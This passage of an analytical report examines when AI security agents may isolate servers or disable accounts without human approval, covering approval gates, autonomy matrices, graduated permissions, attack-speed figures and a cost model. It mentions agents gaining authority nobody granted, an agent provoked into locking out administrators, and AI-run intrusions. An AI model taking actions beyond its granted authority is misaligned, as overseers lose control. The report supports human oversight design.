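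Being able to reverse an action is little help if everyone who could reverse it is locked out. High precision wouldn't prevent this. An intruder really was using some of the disabled accounts, so Defender could count disabling them as correct. Enriquez calls for safeguards based on an account's privileges and for system-wide limits. A simple version would cap the number of accounts the software can disable without a person's approval and prevent it from disabling an emergency administrator's account. A large company would be harder to lock out completely than an 18-user test network, but locking out only its administrators might still be serious.

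Reviewers also need to know that the software has acted. CSO Online recounts an incident from spring 2025 in which one employee typed a password into a fake website. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines. The analysts didn't realise that Defender had made these changes, thought the attack was spreading and called in the security leadership. The containment was quick and apparently correct, but it set off an emergency response that a clear message could have prevented.

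Technical problems can also interfere with release. Some companies route all of a laptop's traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection to the office. trackr.live cites a Microsoft warning that isolation can cut such laptops off from Defender's cloud service, which could leave staff unable to release them remotely. Microsoft also warns that a company's own software may accidentally re-enable an account that Defender has just disabled, for example if it regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. A SOC should test both containment and release before it depends on them.

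### Other products and commercial interests

Companies that sell automatic response make many of the arguments for removing the approval step. In a 2025 post promoting Defender, Microsoft wrote that "every second of delay gives attackers an advantage". The claim is plausible for an attack already in progress, but it leaves out the harm a wrong action can do. When CSO Online asked about Enriquez's findings, a Microsoft spokesperson declined to comment and advised customers to keep attack disruption on, with targeted exceptions where needed.

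SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports on a commercial agent, launched in July, that contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself. Such a product might handle an event like the finance chief's login at eleven in the morning. Acting first looks reasonable then, because the SOC still has time to correct a mistake, but much less reasonable at 4:30. High confidence would be hard to justify at either time, because there is so little evidence to distinguish a thief from the real finance chief.

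Other vendors make the approval step optional. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes an automation that can isolate an infected machine immediately or wait for an administrator's approval, depending on a checkbox. The customer can also set how long the isolation lasts. With a product like this, a company could isolate laptops immediately and require approval for servers, if the product allows different settings for each group.

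Aubley (2026) goes further than containment in *Autonomous AI Defense*, an opinion piece subtitled "It's Time to Take AI Off the Leash", and favours AI that both detects and remediates threats at machine speed. Remediation can include deleting files or rebuilding a machine, which an analyst can't reverse by pressing a release button. If an agent wrongly wiped the payments database, reviewing the decision afterwards wouldn't restore any records the retailer hadn't backed up.

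## The case for deciding in advance

With an approval gate, whoever answers the phone at 2:54 a.m. makes the business judgment, and if the agent contains first, nobody makes it until the server is already offline. People who hold the third view want the company to make this judgment weeks earlier, one kind of action at a time. The retailer's security lead, head of payments and chief operating officer could review the sales figures together on a quiet afternoon. They would see that isolating the payments server at three in the morning loses about ten orders, whereas a stolen payments database would cost far more. They can't know whether a future alert will come from a thief or a migration, but they only have to decide whether they would rather risk isolating the server needlessly or leaving it online during a theft.

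Meeting early also gives them time to improve the options, which an approver with ten minutes can't do. If they find that nobody has tested the standby database for a year, they can test it that week.

Gibson (2026), in *Security teams can give AI more room to act*, reports a similar argument from Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology firm Dariel. Slankamenac notes that even when a company automates a whole investigation, the response may still wait for one person's approval. Slankamenac therefore argues that leadership should name the processes the company can't risk interrupting, and those where an agent may act immediately, even if people later have to reverse one or two per cent of its actions by hand. Slankamenac would still require approval for some actions that are hard to undo or have wide effects, and would forbid others entirely.

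Deciding in advance can help even when a person makes the final choice. NIST's incident guide says responders may choose containment actions more easily and quickly if the organisation already has criteria and procedures. The criteria could cover the type of incident and how long containment should last.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Lenny Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes recording these decisions in one table. It has a row for each security workflow in which an AI agent's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse. Each row sets the agent's autonomy separately for each kind of action, using five levels that Zeltser also summarises for SANS:

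- Manual: a person does all the work.
- Advisory: the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- Supervised: the AI carries out the action after a person approves it.
- Conditional: the AI acts within set limits and a person handles the exceptions.
- Independent: the AI acts alone and a person audits its actions afterwards.

An action that requires human approval is at the Supervised level. Zeltser considers the move from Supervised to Conditional the biggest increase in authority, because the agent no longer needs approval for each action.

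Two of the other four columns name the person who answers for the agent's actions and the gate where someone can approve, override or reverse them. The residual risk column describes the harm that remains possible and the safeguard that limits it. The reevaluation trigger column lists the events that reopen the decision and the date the permission expires.

The two companies might fill in their rows like this:

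| | Payments server | Finance chief's account |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Read logs: Independent. Block an unknown outside address: Conditional. Isolate the server: Conditional from midnight to 6 a.m., otherwise Supervised | Read sign-in records: Independent. End sessions and require a new login: Conditional. Disable the account: Supervised from 6 a.m. to 5 p.m. on banking days, otherwise Conditional |
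| Accountable person | Chief operating officer | Chief executive |
| Gate | By day, the security lead and system owner approve isolation. At night, either can reverse it | In banking hours, the chief executive approves disabling the account, or the general counsel if the chief executive doesn't answer. At other times, either can reverse it |
| Residual risk | An unannounced migration triggers isolation. The standby limits the loss to about 10 orders | A thief who can pass the phone check gets back in. The bank phones the deputy before any large payment |
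| Reevaluation trigger | A wrongful isolation, a failed standby test or a new model. Expires 30 June | A wrongful lockout, a new finance chief or a new model. Expires 30 June |

With these rows, the agent would isolate the payments server at 2:53 a.m. without calling anyone. That would stop a thief about 27 minutes before the copying finished. If the transfer was a migration, the hosting team would have to restart it. In the finance chief's case, the agent would end the sessions at eleven and require a new login, then ask the chief executive whether to disable the account.

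Zeltser sorts actions into five classes: read, write, send, spend and delete. These classes work well for an agent that removes phishing emails but are too coarse for containment. Blocking one address and isolating the payments server would probably both count as writes, so a SOC needs to list its containment actions individually.

Zeltser also suggests making actions reversible so that the agent needs less supervision. If the phishing agent moves messages to a quarantine instead of deleting them, an administrator can restore any that it removed by mistake. Similarly, the retailer's standby database makes a wrongful isolation much less harmful.

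The matrix has no effect until somebody enforces it, so Zeltser wants the security leader to own it and enforce each row through the tools' permission settings, or through a manual check where the tools can't.

### When silence counts as permission

Outsourced security services offer an older and simpler way to settle authority in advance. The security company Sophos sells managed detection and response (MDR), in which its own SOC watches customers' systems and responds to attacks. Sophos' *MDR threat response* describes three modes:

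- Notify Only: Sophos investigates to a limited extent and reports what it finds, but can't contain anything.
- Collaborate: Sophos investigates and recommends actions, but needs the customer's written authorisation before it responds.
- Authorize: Sophos contains the threat and then informs the customer.

Under Collaborate, the customer can tick a box that lets Sophos act when it can't reach anyone. According to Sophos' *MDR settings*, the customer must list a primary contact and may add a second and a third. During an active threat, Sophos phones each in turn. If nobody acknowledges the calls and the box is ticked, Sophos proceeds as if the customer had chosen Authorize. If the box isn't ticked, Sophos still needs permission.

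With the box, silence counts as permission, but under a rule that the customer chose while calm. It works like a timeout default, except that a round of unanswered phone calls triggers it instead of a fixed number of minutes. If each contact has a 60% chance of answering at night, the box would apply in 40% of night-time incidents for a customer with one contact. With three contacts who answer independently, that falls to about 6%. The figure would be higher if the contacts were often unreachable at the same time, for example because they were on the same flight to a conference.

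A contact who answers but can't decide might cause more trouble than one who doesn't answer. The box applies only when nobody acknowledges Sophos's attempts to reach them, so a manager who answers "let me check with payments" may leave Sophos waiting for written permission. The customer should tell its contacts what to do and whom to call when they are unsure.

The modes are also much less precise than a matrix. A customer who wants Sophos to isolate laptops at night may give it the same authority over the payments server. Customers can exclude sensitive devices from Live Response, the tool that gives Sophos remote access, but this may not prevent Sophos from isolating them. Excluding those devices could also make an attack on them harder to investigate.

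Sophos (2026) reports that AI closed 52% of MDR cases over the past year without human intervention. When AI had authority to resolve a case, the automated response came 89 seconds after the case opened. Analysts still make decisions about unfamiliar attacks, and they make high-stakes decisions before anyone acts. These are the company's own figures for a product it sells, and they don't include the AI's error rate. The 89-second figure covers only cases that Sophos considered suitable for automation.

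### Setting the limits

A permission needs tighter limits than "the agent may isolate servers at night". The retailer might write the one for the payments server like this:

> Between midnight and 6 a.m., the agent may isolate PAY-DB-01 without asking if:
>
> - the server is sending data to an address it has never contacted, and an account is copying tables that no scheduled job copies;
> - the standby has passed a test in the last ten minutes and shows no sign of an intruder; and
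> - the change calendar lists no migration, and the sales calendar lists no promotion.
>
> The agent may do this once a night and must phone the security lead immediately. This permission ends on 30 June.

The permission covers only one named server, not the standby or any other database. It specifies the evidence the agent needs, rather than a confidence score. Fixed rules should check the conditions, as at an approval gate.

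Some tools already support limits like these. Triage Warden's *Agentic AI Response* shows how a SOC can set different autonomy levels for particular hours and weekdays. A rule can run past midnight, such as from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., so a team should test whether its Friday rule still applies at 2 a.m. on Saturday. The tool can also cap how many actions the agent takes per hour and how many targets one action affects. These caps would help against an intruder who provokes the agent into locking out every administrator.

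However, Triage Warden also has a list of protected assets, such as production systems and domain controllers, that always require human approval. *Governing Autonomous Response*, from the security services company Vijilan, similarly recommends keeping critical production systems and executive accounts behind human approval, regardless of the software's confidence level. If the retailer followed this advice, it would have to drop its night-time permission.

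Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), advises organisations that use AI agents in cyber defence to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to keep human approval for high-impact actions. Isolating the payments server at three in the morning hardly counts as high-impact if a standby is working, but without one it would stop all sales, and the agent should ask for approval first. A company that wants to avoid night calls can relabel almost anything as low-impact, so someone outside the security operations centre should check the impact estimate.

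### Widening and withdrawing a permission

A more capable agent doesn't have to get more authority. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision separate from what the agent can do. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) points out that a simple program may have permission to carry out one pre-approved repair even though it can't diagnose anything. Zeltser wants agents to earn wider permissions through their track record and lose them if that record worsens.

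*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair network faults at a major cloud provider and gain authority in stages. They first give advice, then act with prior approval, then act with human review afterwards, and finally act alone on approved kinds of incident. To move up a stage, they must meet targets over a minimum period for several measures, including success rate, unnecessary actions and how often people override them. If failures in one category pass a limit, the system automatically reduces the agents' authority for that category. A rise in failures across all categories can return the whole system to giving advice.

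According to Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure Networking group, the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood faults by itself. It takes unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these has visibly affected customers. This is encouraging evidence that graduated authority can work in a large live system, but security is harder. The network system checks that spare equipment can take over before it acts, and it doesn't have to deal with attackers who deliberately hide the problem.

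Malik doesn't publish the numerical targets for promotion, but a SOC can set its own. Suppose the retailer wants to let its agent isolate sales laptops without asking. For several months the agent only recommends isolation, and a reviewer later establishes whether each laptop was compromised. If 300 independent recommendations contain no error, the true error rate *p* could still be above zero. Its 95% upper bound is the rate at which an agent would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

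(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such recommendations are wrong. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean cases, so with 30 clean cases the retailer could conclude only that the error rate is probably below 10%.

A rule that promotes the agent only after 300 clean recommendations is strict, since even an agent that makes one mistake per 1,000 recommendations would fail it about a quarter of the time. The retailer could instead allow one error in 473 recommendations, which gives the same 1% upper bound on the error rate. It should choose the rule before it starts counting, because if it restarted the count after every error, an agent that was wrong 1% of the time would eventually produce 300 clean recommendations in a row, on average after about 1,900 recommendations.

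The 300 cases must also be independent and similar to the decisions the agent will make alone. If one malicious email infects 200 laptops, the agent's 200 correct recommendations are closer to one case than to 200. The reviewer should check what happened on each laptop instead of counting approvals, because an approver who accepts everything would give any agent a perfect record.

The retailer can't use this rule for the payments server. If the agent recommends isolating it twice a year, collecting 300 cases would take 150 years. Drills and replays of past incidents can reveal obvious faults, but they can't establish a 1% error rate for such a rare decision. The night-time permission has to be justified instead by how little harm a mistake would do.

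A new model creates a similar problem. Zeltser treats a significant change of model as grounds for reopening the decision, because the agent was given its autonomy based on its results with the old one. *Soei* (2026) proposes automatically reducing a coding agent's autonomy if its results get worse after an upgrade. A SOC with 25 laptop cases a month needs a year to collect 300, and it may well change models before then. It could give the new model the stored evidence from old cases and compare the recommendations, as long as the model can't see how those cases ended.

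The rule for withdrawing a permission should fit the number and seriousness of the mistakes. Zeltser gives the example of reconsidering the phishing agent's autonomy if it removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. If the agent removed 10,000 messages in that time, two mistakes would still mean 99.98% precision, so a limit on the error rate might make more sense. One wrongful isolation of the payments server is enough reason for the people who granted that permission to meet again.

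### Changed conditions and unfamiliar attacks

A permission can become unsuitable even if the agent stays the same. The retailer might agree in April that isolation at night would lose it ten orders, then open a shop in May in Australia, where it is afternoon during those hours. The April estimate would then be far too low, but the agent would still have permission to act.

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes continually checking the conditions a permission depends on and reducing the agent's authority when they no longer hold. For example, a company might approve a trading agent for normal markets. During a severe disruption, the system could lower the agent's trading limits or require human approval. It could also reject an order the agent had queued under the old limits. Shajari tested this only with simulated trading, and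 the method depends on the system being able to identify which conditions matter. The retailer's system, for instance, would need data showing that the Australian shop uses PAY-DB-01.

No system can check for a confidential deal that nobody recorded, but a crude limit can help protect one. The finance chief's row requires approval until five on every banking day, so it covers today's acquisition payment. It also slows the response on all the ordinary days.

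Some incidents won't fit any row. The usual advice is for the agent to ask a person, as it does when an action matches no rule at an approval gate. Malik's system uses statistical methods to detect unfamiliar incidents and sends them to people. NIST likewise recommends that responders always be able to choose containment actions manually, even where the organisation has automated some of them. Asking a person is sensible, but the company then responds most slowly to the attacks it understands least. Its approvers also need regular practice, because they will get few requests and most will be difficult.

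An incident that only appears to fit a row may be worse. The unannounced migration meets every condition in the night-time permission, so the agent would isolate the server without asking. Supporters of deciding in advance can accept this because they chose the limits so that such a mistake would do little harm. Their case is much weaker where they can't limit the harm.

### Exemptions for executives

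Some SOCs protect senior people from automatic lockouts. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a practitioner's runbook, requires approval from tier 3 or management before software can disable an account on its "do not disable" list for executives. Like an exemption in Defender, such a list also protects an attacker who has taken over a listed account, and anyone who wants to redirect a large payment has good reason to target the finance chief's account.

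The exemption can be much narrower. The company could require approval only for disabling the account and let the agent end sessions, demand a new login and alert the bank on its own. It could also limit the exemption to banking hours, as in the matrix row. If the agent disables an account at midnight, administrators can restore it before the banks open. Executives could accept stricter sign-in rules, such as a physical security key instead of a phone code, to compensate for slower containment.

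The company should choose people for the list because locking them out would stop particular work, not because of their job titles, and remove them when that work ends. A deputy who can release payments may need the same treatment as the finance chief, while a board member who only reads email probably doesn't.

### Authority that nobody decided to give

An agent can also gain authority without anyone clearly deciding to grant it. Trent (2026), in *Don't Anoint the Agents*, worries that companies are giving agents authority faster than they set boundaries and name people who are accountable. Zeltser cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security work under strict policy, and 39% said they used it informally, with no policy. The survey covers all security work, so it doesn't show how many agents can isolate machines without permission, but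 it makes Trent's worry plausible.

Outsourcing can have the same effect. A Sophos customer who chose the Authorize setting when human analysts did most of the work may never have considered whether AI should have that authority. Sophos's AI now closes half the cases, but the setting looks the same.

In reply, Zeltser suggests starting with two or three rows that record the authority the company's AI already has. This could be uncomfortable, because a SOC may find that an agent it thought only gave advice can disable accounts. Expiry dates also help by making someone renew each permission, but only if that person checks the record first. An executive who renews forty rows in one meeting probably won't. The company also has to decide what happens when nobody renews a permission. Returning the action to Supervised is usually safer, but the people on call need to know before the change takes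 effect. Otherwise, they may first learn that a permission has expired from an unexpected approval request at 2:54 a.m.

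## How fast attacks move and how long approval takes

Whether a company has time to ask a person for approval depends on how soon an attacker does serious damage and how soon somebody answers. Security companies publish many figures on how fast attackers move, but these are easy to misread because each one measures a different interval.

CrowdStrike (2026) reports breakout time, which runs from an attacker's first access to the move onto another system. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, covers how quickly one criminal group passes its access to another and how long intruders go unnoticed. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) and Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) both give times to data theft. The figures are mostly for 2025:

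| Measure | Timing starts | Timing stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (CrowdStrike) | First access | Move onto another system | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest |
| Hand-off (Mandiant) | First group's access | A second group has access | Median of 22 seconds, against more than 8 hours in 2022 |
| Reaching the login servers (Sophos) | First access | First attempt on Active Directory, which controls Windows logins | Median of 3.4 hours |
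| Data theft in fast cases (Palo Alto Networks) | First access | Data theft | 72 minutes |
| Data theft (Sophos) | Start of the attack | Data theft | About 79 hours |
| Time undetected (Mandiant) | First access | Someone discovers the intruder | Median of 14 days |

### What the attack figures measure

An approver has less than the full 29 minutes, because breakout time is counted from first access, when the SOC usually knows nothing, and the approver can't respond until the agent sends its request. Suppose an attacker breaks out after 29 minutes, the first alert comes after 15, and the agent investigates for three. The approver then has 11 minutes, minus the time the isolation takes. If the first alert comes after 30 minutes, the attacker has already broken out before the agent can request approval.

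But after breakout to a second machine, an attacker still has to find something worth stealing or encrypting before doing damage. An approver who answers in the 35th minute may be too late to keep the attack on one machine but still in time to protect the payments server.

CrowdStrike's average breakout time also covers only criminal groups, and it leaves out attackers whom defenders stop on the first machine. The average has fallen quickly. CrowdStrike reports a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. A SOC needs to know what share of attackers would beat a ten-minute deadline, and an average doesn't give that share.

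An approver has even less chance of acting within the 22-second hand-off. The hand-off is this short because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original infection. According to Mandiant, the second group can then use that access "on their own timeline", which might mean the same minute or the following week. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that an earlier compromise was the way in for 30% of ransomware operations, double the share in 2024. A minor infection on a sales laptop therefore shouldn't wait in a queue until morning. Mandiant advises removing the intruder while only one system is involved, and at that stage a low-impact action is usually enough.

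KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives 72 minutes as the time to data theft in the fastest quarter of intrusions, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. Sophos's figure of 79 hours comes from a different set of victims, 84% of them organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees.

Sophos also found that the theft typically happened 1.87 hours before anyone detected the attack. Even instant approval would then come too late to prevent the theft. Ransomware presents the same problem, since Mandiant found that the victim learned of the attack from the attacker in 44% of cases. Many companies would gain more from detecting attacks sooner than from removing the approval step.

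Attacks on accounts can be quicker, because a thief who only wants someone's email doesn't need to move to another machine. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described a criminal group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. A thief that fast could copy the finance chief's mailbox before the chief executive receives the approval request at 11:05. But the acquisition payment isn't due until five, so the company might still have hours to protect it.

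### Attacks run by AI agents

Investigators saw little AI in the attacks of 2025. In that year's cases, Sophos confirmed one attacker's use of generative AI, a fake video, and Mandiant didn't consider AI the direct cause of the year's breaches. But *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that, with AI, attackers now need minutes rather than days to find passwords, spread and steal data. The averages for 2025 may therefore already overstate how much time approvers have.

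On CNN in November, the security specialist David Kennedy described an attack in which AI agents got past a company's two-factor authentication, stole data and encrypted its file system in 14 minutes, according to International Business Times UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026). Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) adds that the company noticed nothing for about four and a half hours, until its systems produced errors and restarted. An approval gate would have made no difference, because no alert had prompted an action to approve. If an alert had come five minutes into the attack and the investigation had taken two minutes, an approver would have had seven minutes to decide before the attack finished. Kennedy named neither the company nor the flaw, so other investigators can't check how typical the attack was.

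Two other cases suggest that such speeds are plausible. Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, reports that an AI agent's attempt to break into one of Amazon's decoy servers took 12.7 minutes and involved almost no human help. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) describes how attackers who had found a company's cloud credentials obtained administrator rights in under ten minutes.

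Other attackers who used AI took much longer. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a break-in that lasted just under ten hours, and *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes one that lasted 72 hours. Each would once have taken weeks. *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* (Elastic Security Labs) describes an AI-run intrusion that included 56 commands in 141 milliseconds, but the whole campaign lasted 16 days. No person could have intervened during that burst, but an approver would have had plenty of time before or after it, provided the SOC had noticed the intruder.

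### Where the approver's time goes

Approval latency, the time from the agent's request to the approver's decision, has five parts: delivering the request, getting the approver's attention, reading, consulting other people and deciding.

Participants took about half a minute to read and judge with Hossain and colleagues' best display, and over two minutes per alert with ContextBuddy. But they were awake, at a screen and expecting a question. An approver at 2:54 a.m. has to hear the phone, wake up and sign in before reading anything.

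A request should arrive within seconds by phone or pager, but one sent to an unwatched inbox might sit there all weekend. Consulting someone else is probably the longest part of many answered requests, because the security lead has to wait for that person to pick up the phone. It is also the step where a human approver can add the most. If a company shortens the deadline to three minutes, the security lead can still read the request but usually won't have time to call anyone about it.

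The ten-minute deadline in the retailer's case is an assumption. The industry figures above can't confirm it, because they measure how fast attackers move, not how long approvers take. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a survey of 25 technology and security leaders. None of the 19 whose organisations had agents in live use let them take high-risk actions without a person. All 19 therefore depend on people answering, but the survey doesn't report how long they take. Another company's figure would be a poor guide for a SOC anyway, because the delay depends on the SOC's own rota, phones and chain of authority.

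Approval times at night and on weekends matter more than an average over the whole week would suggest. Sophos found that attackers launched 88.1% of ransomware outside business hours. If attacks were spread evenly, about 70% would fall outside a working week of 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday. Attackers seem to favour the night. In 321 cases with a known starting time, 37.1% of attacks began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., which is 17% of the day. Testing an approval process only on weekday afternoons would miss the harder conditions at night and on weekends.

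### Five days without an answer at a Darktrace customer

*Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019), published by the security company Darktrace, describes a customer that ran the company's response product, Antigena, in human confirmation mode, which required a person to approve each action. The software recommended the right action, but nobody approved it.

| When | What the attacker did | What Antigena would have done with approval |
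|---|---|---|
| Start | A device downloaded a program from a server that no other device had ever contacted | Block connections to that server |
| Soon afterwards | The device contacted the server again, then other suspicious addresses | Block all the device's outgoing traffic |
| Next | It made more than 160,000 failed attempts to connect to other machines | Escalate further |
| Next four days | Nothing unusual, until the device contacted another suspicious address | No action reported |
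| A day later | It tried to spread to 38 machines and infected 28 | At 08:03, limit the device to its normal behaviour; at 08:43, block all its outgoing traffic |
| End | 40 devices encrypted files | Quarantine the devices |

Heinemeyer, who works for Darktrace, presents this as a case for letting the software act without approval. The timeline only partly supports that argument, because approval never came. Approving the first request would probably have stopped the attack even if it had taken a whole day. Even on the last morning, 40 minutes passed between the two recommendations.

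Heinemeyer doesn't explain why. The requests may have gone somewhere nobody looked, or the team may have learned to ignore them after too many false alarms. Those problems need different solutions, and having faster approvers wouldn't solve either of them. The first recommendation was to block a single outside server, which few people would call a high-impact action. The case is therefore a good argument against requiring approval for everything, but weaker evidence about high-impact decisions like isolating the payments server.

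### Disconnecting in time at Co-op

Co-op, a British retail and services group, disconnected part of its network during an attack in 2025. Its chief digital information officer, Rob Elsey, and its general counsel, Dominic Kendal-Ward, described the decisions to Parliament in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

On Friday 25 April, an attacker posed as a Co-op employee, answered security questions and got the employee's account reset, then began to misuse it about an hour later. Co-op's software restricted the account and alerted staff within minutes, and staff had logged in within the hour. They spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts. By Sunday they had also restricted remote access to the company's systems, which kept some colleagues from working at home.

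The following Thursday by Elsey's account, or Friday 2 May by Kendal-Ward's, software inside the network tried to contact an attacker's website, which is often how ransomware arrives. Co-op's defences automatically blocked the known addresses. Staff then traced the source and paused all communication in that zone of the network. Elsey explained that with 4,000 contacts a minute, they couldn't be sure the list included every harmful address. The retailer faces the same choice between blocking one address and isolating the whole server.

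Co-op kept the pause in place for about a week while it rebuilt some 40 important systems, and it restored service after around 14 days. During the disruption, its depots went back to manual processes and its legal business stopped taking new clients. Shops, online sales and payments kept running because they were on separate parts of the network.

Co-op prevented the ransomware but not the theft of members' names, contact details and dates of birth. Both witnesses had an interest in presenting the response well, but the attackers gave the same explanation for the lack of ransomware. *UK Supermarket Avoided Ransomware Because 'They Yanked Their Own Plug,' Hackers Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports the attackers' complaint to the BBC that Co-op had taken its systems offline before they could encrypt them.

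Software took the narrow actions at Co-op within minutes, which gave people time to decide on the broad one. It also helped that the leadership had rehearsed this kind of attack. Kendal-Ward said the most useful part of the preparation was working out how they would make decisions under pressure. The testimony doesn't include the time between the first sign of ransomware and the decision to pause the zone, so it is unclear whether a ten-minute deadline would have been long enough.

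### Which attacks leave time to ask

Defenders have seconds at best to save the next machine once ransomware has started encrypting or when a scripted attack runs without a pause. A person can help in these cases mainly by approving actions in advance. Even software may be too slow, since automatic isolation at QNET took 128 seconds from detection, more than four times as long as the fastest breakout.

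Defenders often have minutes to respond when an intruder copies data in bulk from a database or moves by hand from one machine to the next. In the retailer's case, the copying would run from 2:50 until about 3:20, so isolation at 3:04 would save roughly half the data, but none would be saved if the approver didn't wake until 3:20.

Spies can give defenders days or even months to respond. In Mandiant's data, espionage went undetected for a median of 122 days, so a ten-minute phone call for approval would rarely matter once the SOC had found the intruder. A criminal who gains a foothold and waits can also give defenders days, but that time can end without warning, as it did when a quiet device at Darktrace's customer began to infect others. It is therefore best for the agent to ask for approval at the first signs of an attack, while a small action may still be enough.

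To find out whether its own approvers are quick enough, a company needs a record of each incident with the times of:

- the attacker's first access;
- the first alert;
- the agent's request;
- the moment the approver opened it;
- the decision;
- the moment the containment took effect; and
- the attacker's next harmful step.

The most useful measure is the share of incidents in which containment took effect before the harmful step, with nights and weekends counted separately. Average latency can be misleading because it leaves out requests that are never answered. If approvers answer 80 of 100 requests in three minutes each and never answer the other 20, the average is still three minutes.

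If containment works, nobody learns when the attacker would have taken the next step, but exercises can help estimate this. Mandiant recommends red teams to measure how quickly staff detect and respond to realistic attacks. The retailer could have such a team attack a copy of the payments server at night without warning the approvers. Only four of the 25 leaders in the survey Faye reports had tested any incident involving AI.

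If approvers answered on time in all 30 night drills, that would show only that they probably miss fewer than about 10% of requests, by the same arithmetic as for the laptop recommendations. But even the first drill might reveal a problem, such as the security lead's phone being on silent.

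## When waiting costs more than a wrong action

An attacker can do a lot of damage in the minutes an approver needs to answer, but an agent that never waits will sometimes take a healthy server offline. A simple model of these two harms can show how sure the agent should be before it acts without asking.

### The break-even probability

The model uses five quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the attack is real
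- *D*, the cost of containment, mainly lost business
- *L*, the loss if nobody ever contains a real attack
- *T*, the approval latency
- *H(T)*, the damage a real attacker does before the approval arrives

Attackers move at different speeds, so the model uses the average damage, E[*H(T)*].

If the agent acts at once, the company pays *D* whether or not the attack is real. Suppose instead that the agent asks a perfect approver, who approves every real attack and refuses every false alarm. A false alarm then costs nothing, while a real attack costs *D* plus the damage done during the wait. On average, asking is cheaper when

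*p*(*D* + E[*H(T)*]) < *D*

Subtracting *pD* from both sides gives

*p* · E[*H(T)*] < (1 − *p*) · *D*

The left side is the expected damage from waiting, and the right side is the expected cost of containing a server that nobody attacked. They are equal at the break-even probability:

*p\** = *D* / (*D* + E[*H(T)*])

The agent should ask below *p\** and act at once above it.

For the payments server, suppose the standby is out of service, so isolation stops all sales. A real attack costs $2 million, and the retailer loses all of it at the moment the attacker spreads to other systems. Suppose also that the time until the attacker spreads follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 29 minutes, borrowed from CrowdStrike's average breakout time. This means that an attacker who hasn't spread yet always has the same chance, about 3.4%, of doing so in the next minute. The average damage is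 then

E[*H(T)*] = *L*(1 − e^(−*T*/29))

| Approval arrives after | Average damage from a real attack | Act at once above, if *D* = $200,000 | Act at once above, if *D* = $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $68,000 | 75% | 94% |
| 5 minutes | $317,000 | 39% | 76% |
| 15 minutes | $808,000 | 20% | 55% |

These figures are only illustrative. CrowdStrike's clock starts at the attacker's first access, while the clock here starts when the agent sends its request.

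The smaller *D* might apply on an ordinary afternoon and the larger one on the busiest shopping day of the year. In both cases the threshold depends heavily on how quickly approvers answer. A retailer that finds its approvers too slow could therefore pay for faster ones instead of removing the gate.

The exact pattern of damage matters less here. If a thief copied the data at a steady rate over 30 minutes, a five-minute wait would cost a sixth of the $2 million, and the threshold for the smaller *D* would be about 38% instead of 39%. If ransomware were certain to strike before anyone answered, the threshold would fall to 9%, but the agent still shouldn't isolate the server on every faint suspicion.

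With a working standby, isolation at three in the morning would lose the retailer only about ten orders. If each is worth $100, *D* is $1,000, and acting at once is better than a five-minute wait whenever *p* is above 0.3%. This supports the kind of night-time permission in the retailer's autonomy matrix, although staff time spent checking interrupted payments would raise the cost somewhat.

### Ignoring, asking and acting

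The comparison between acting and asking comes from research on office software. In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. It also worked with a value for each of four outcomes: acting or not acting, when the user did or didn't want help. The expected value of acting was

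*p* · *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(act, unwanted)

The expected value of doing nothing has the same form, and at one threshold probability it equals the expected value of acting. Horvitz then added asking as a third option. A question annoys people less than an unwanted action but helps them less than immediately taking an action they want. This typically produces two thresholds. The program does nothing when the probability is below the lower threshold, asks when it is between the two and acts when it is above the higher one.

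For the payments server, *p\** is the upper threshold. The model has no lower one so far, because asking a perfect approver about a false alarm costs nothing. Real approvers make mistakes. Suppose they approve a share *a* of requests about real attacks and a share *b* of requests about false alarms. A refused request about a real attack costs the full *L*, and an approved false alarm costs *D*. Asking now beats acting at once when

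*p*[*a* · E[*H(T)*] + (1 − *a*)(*L* − *D*)] < (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*D*

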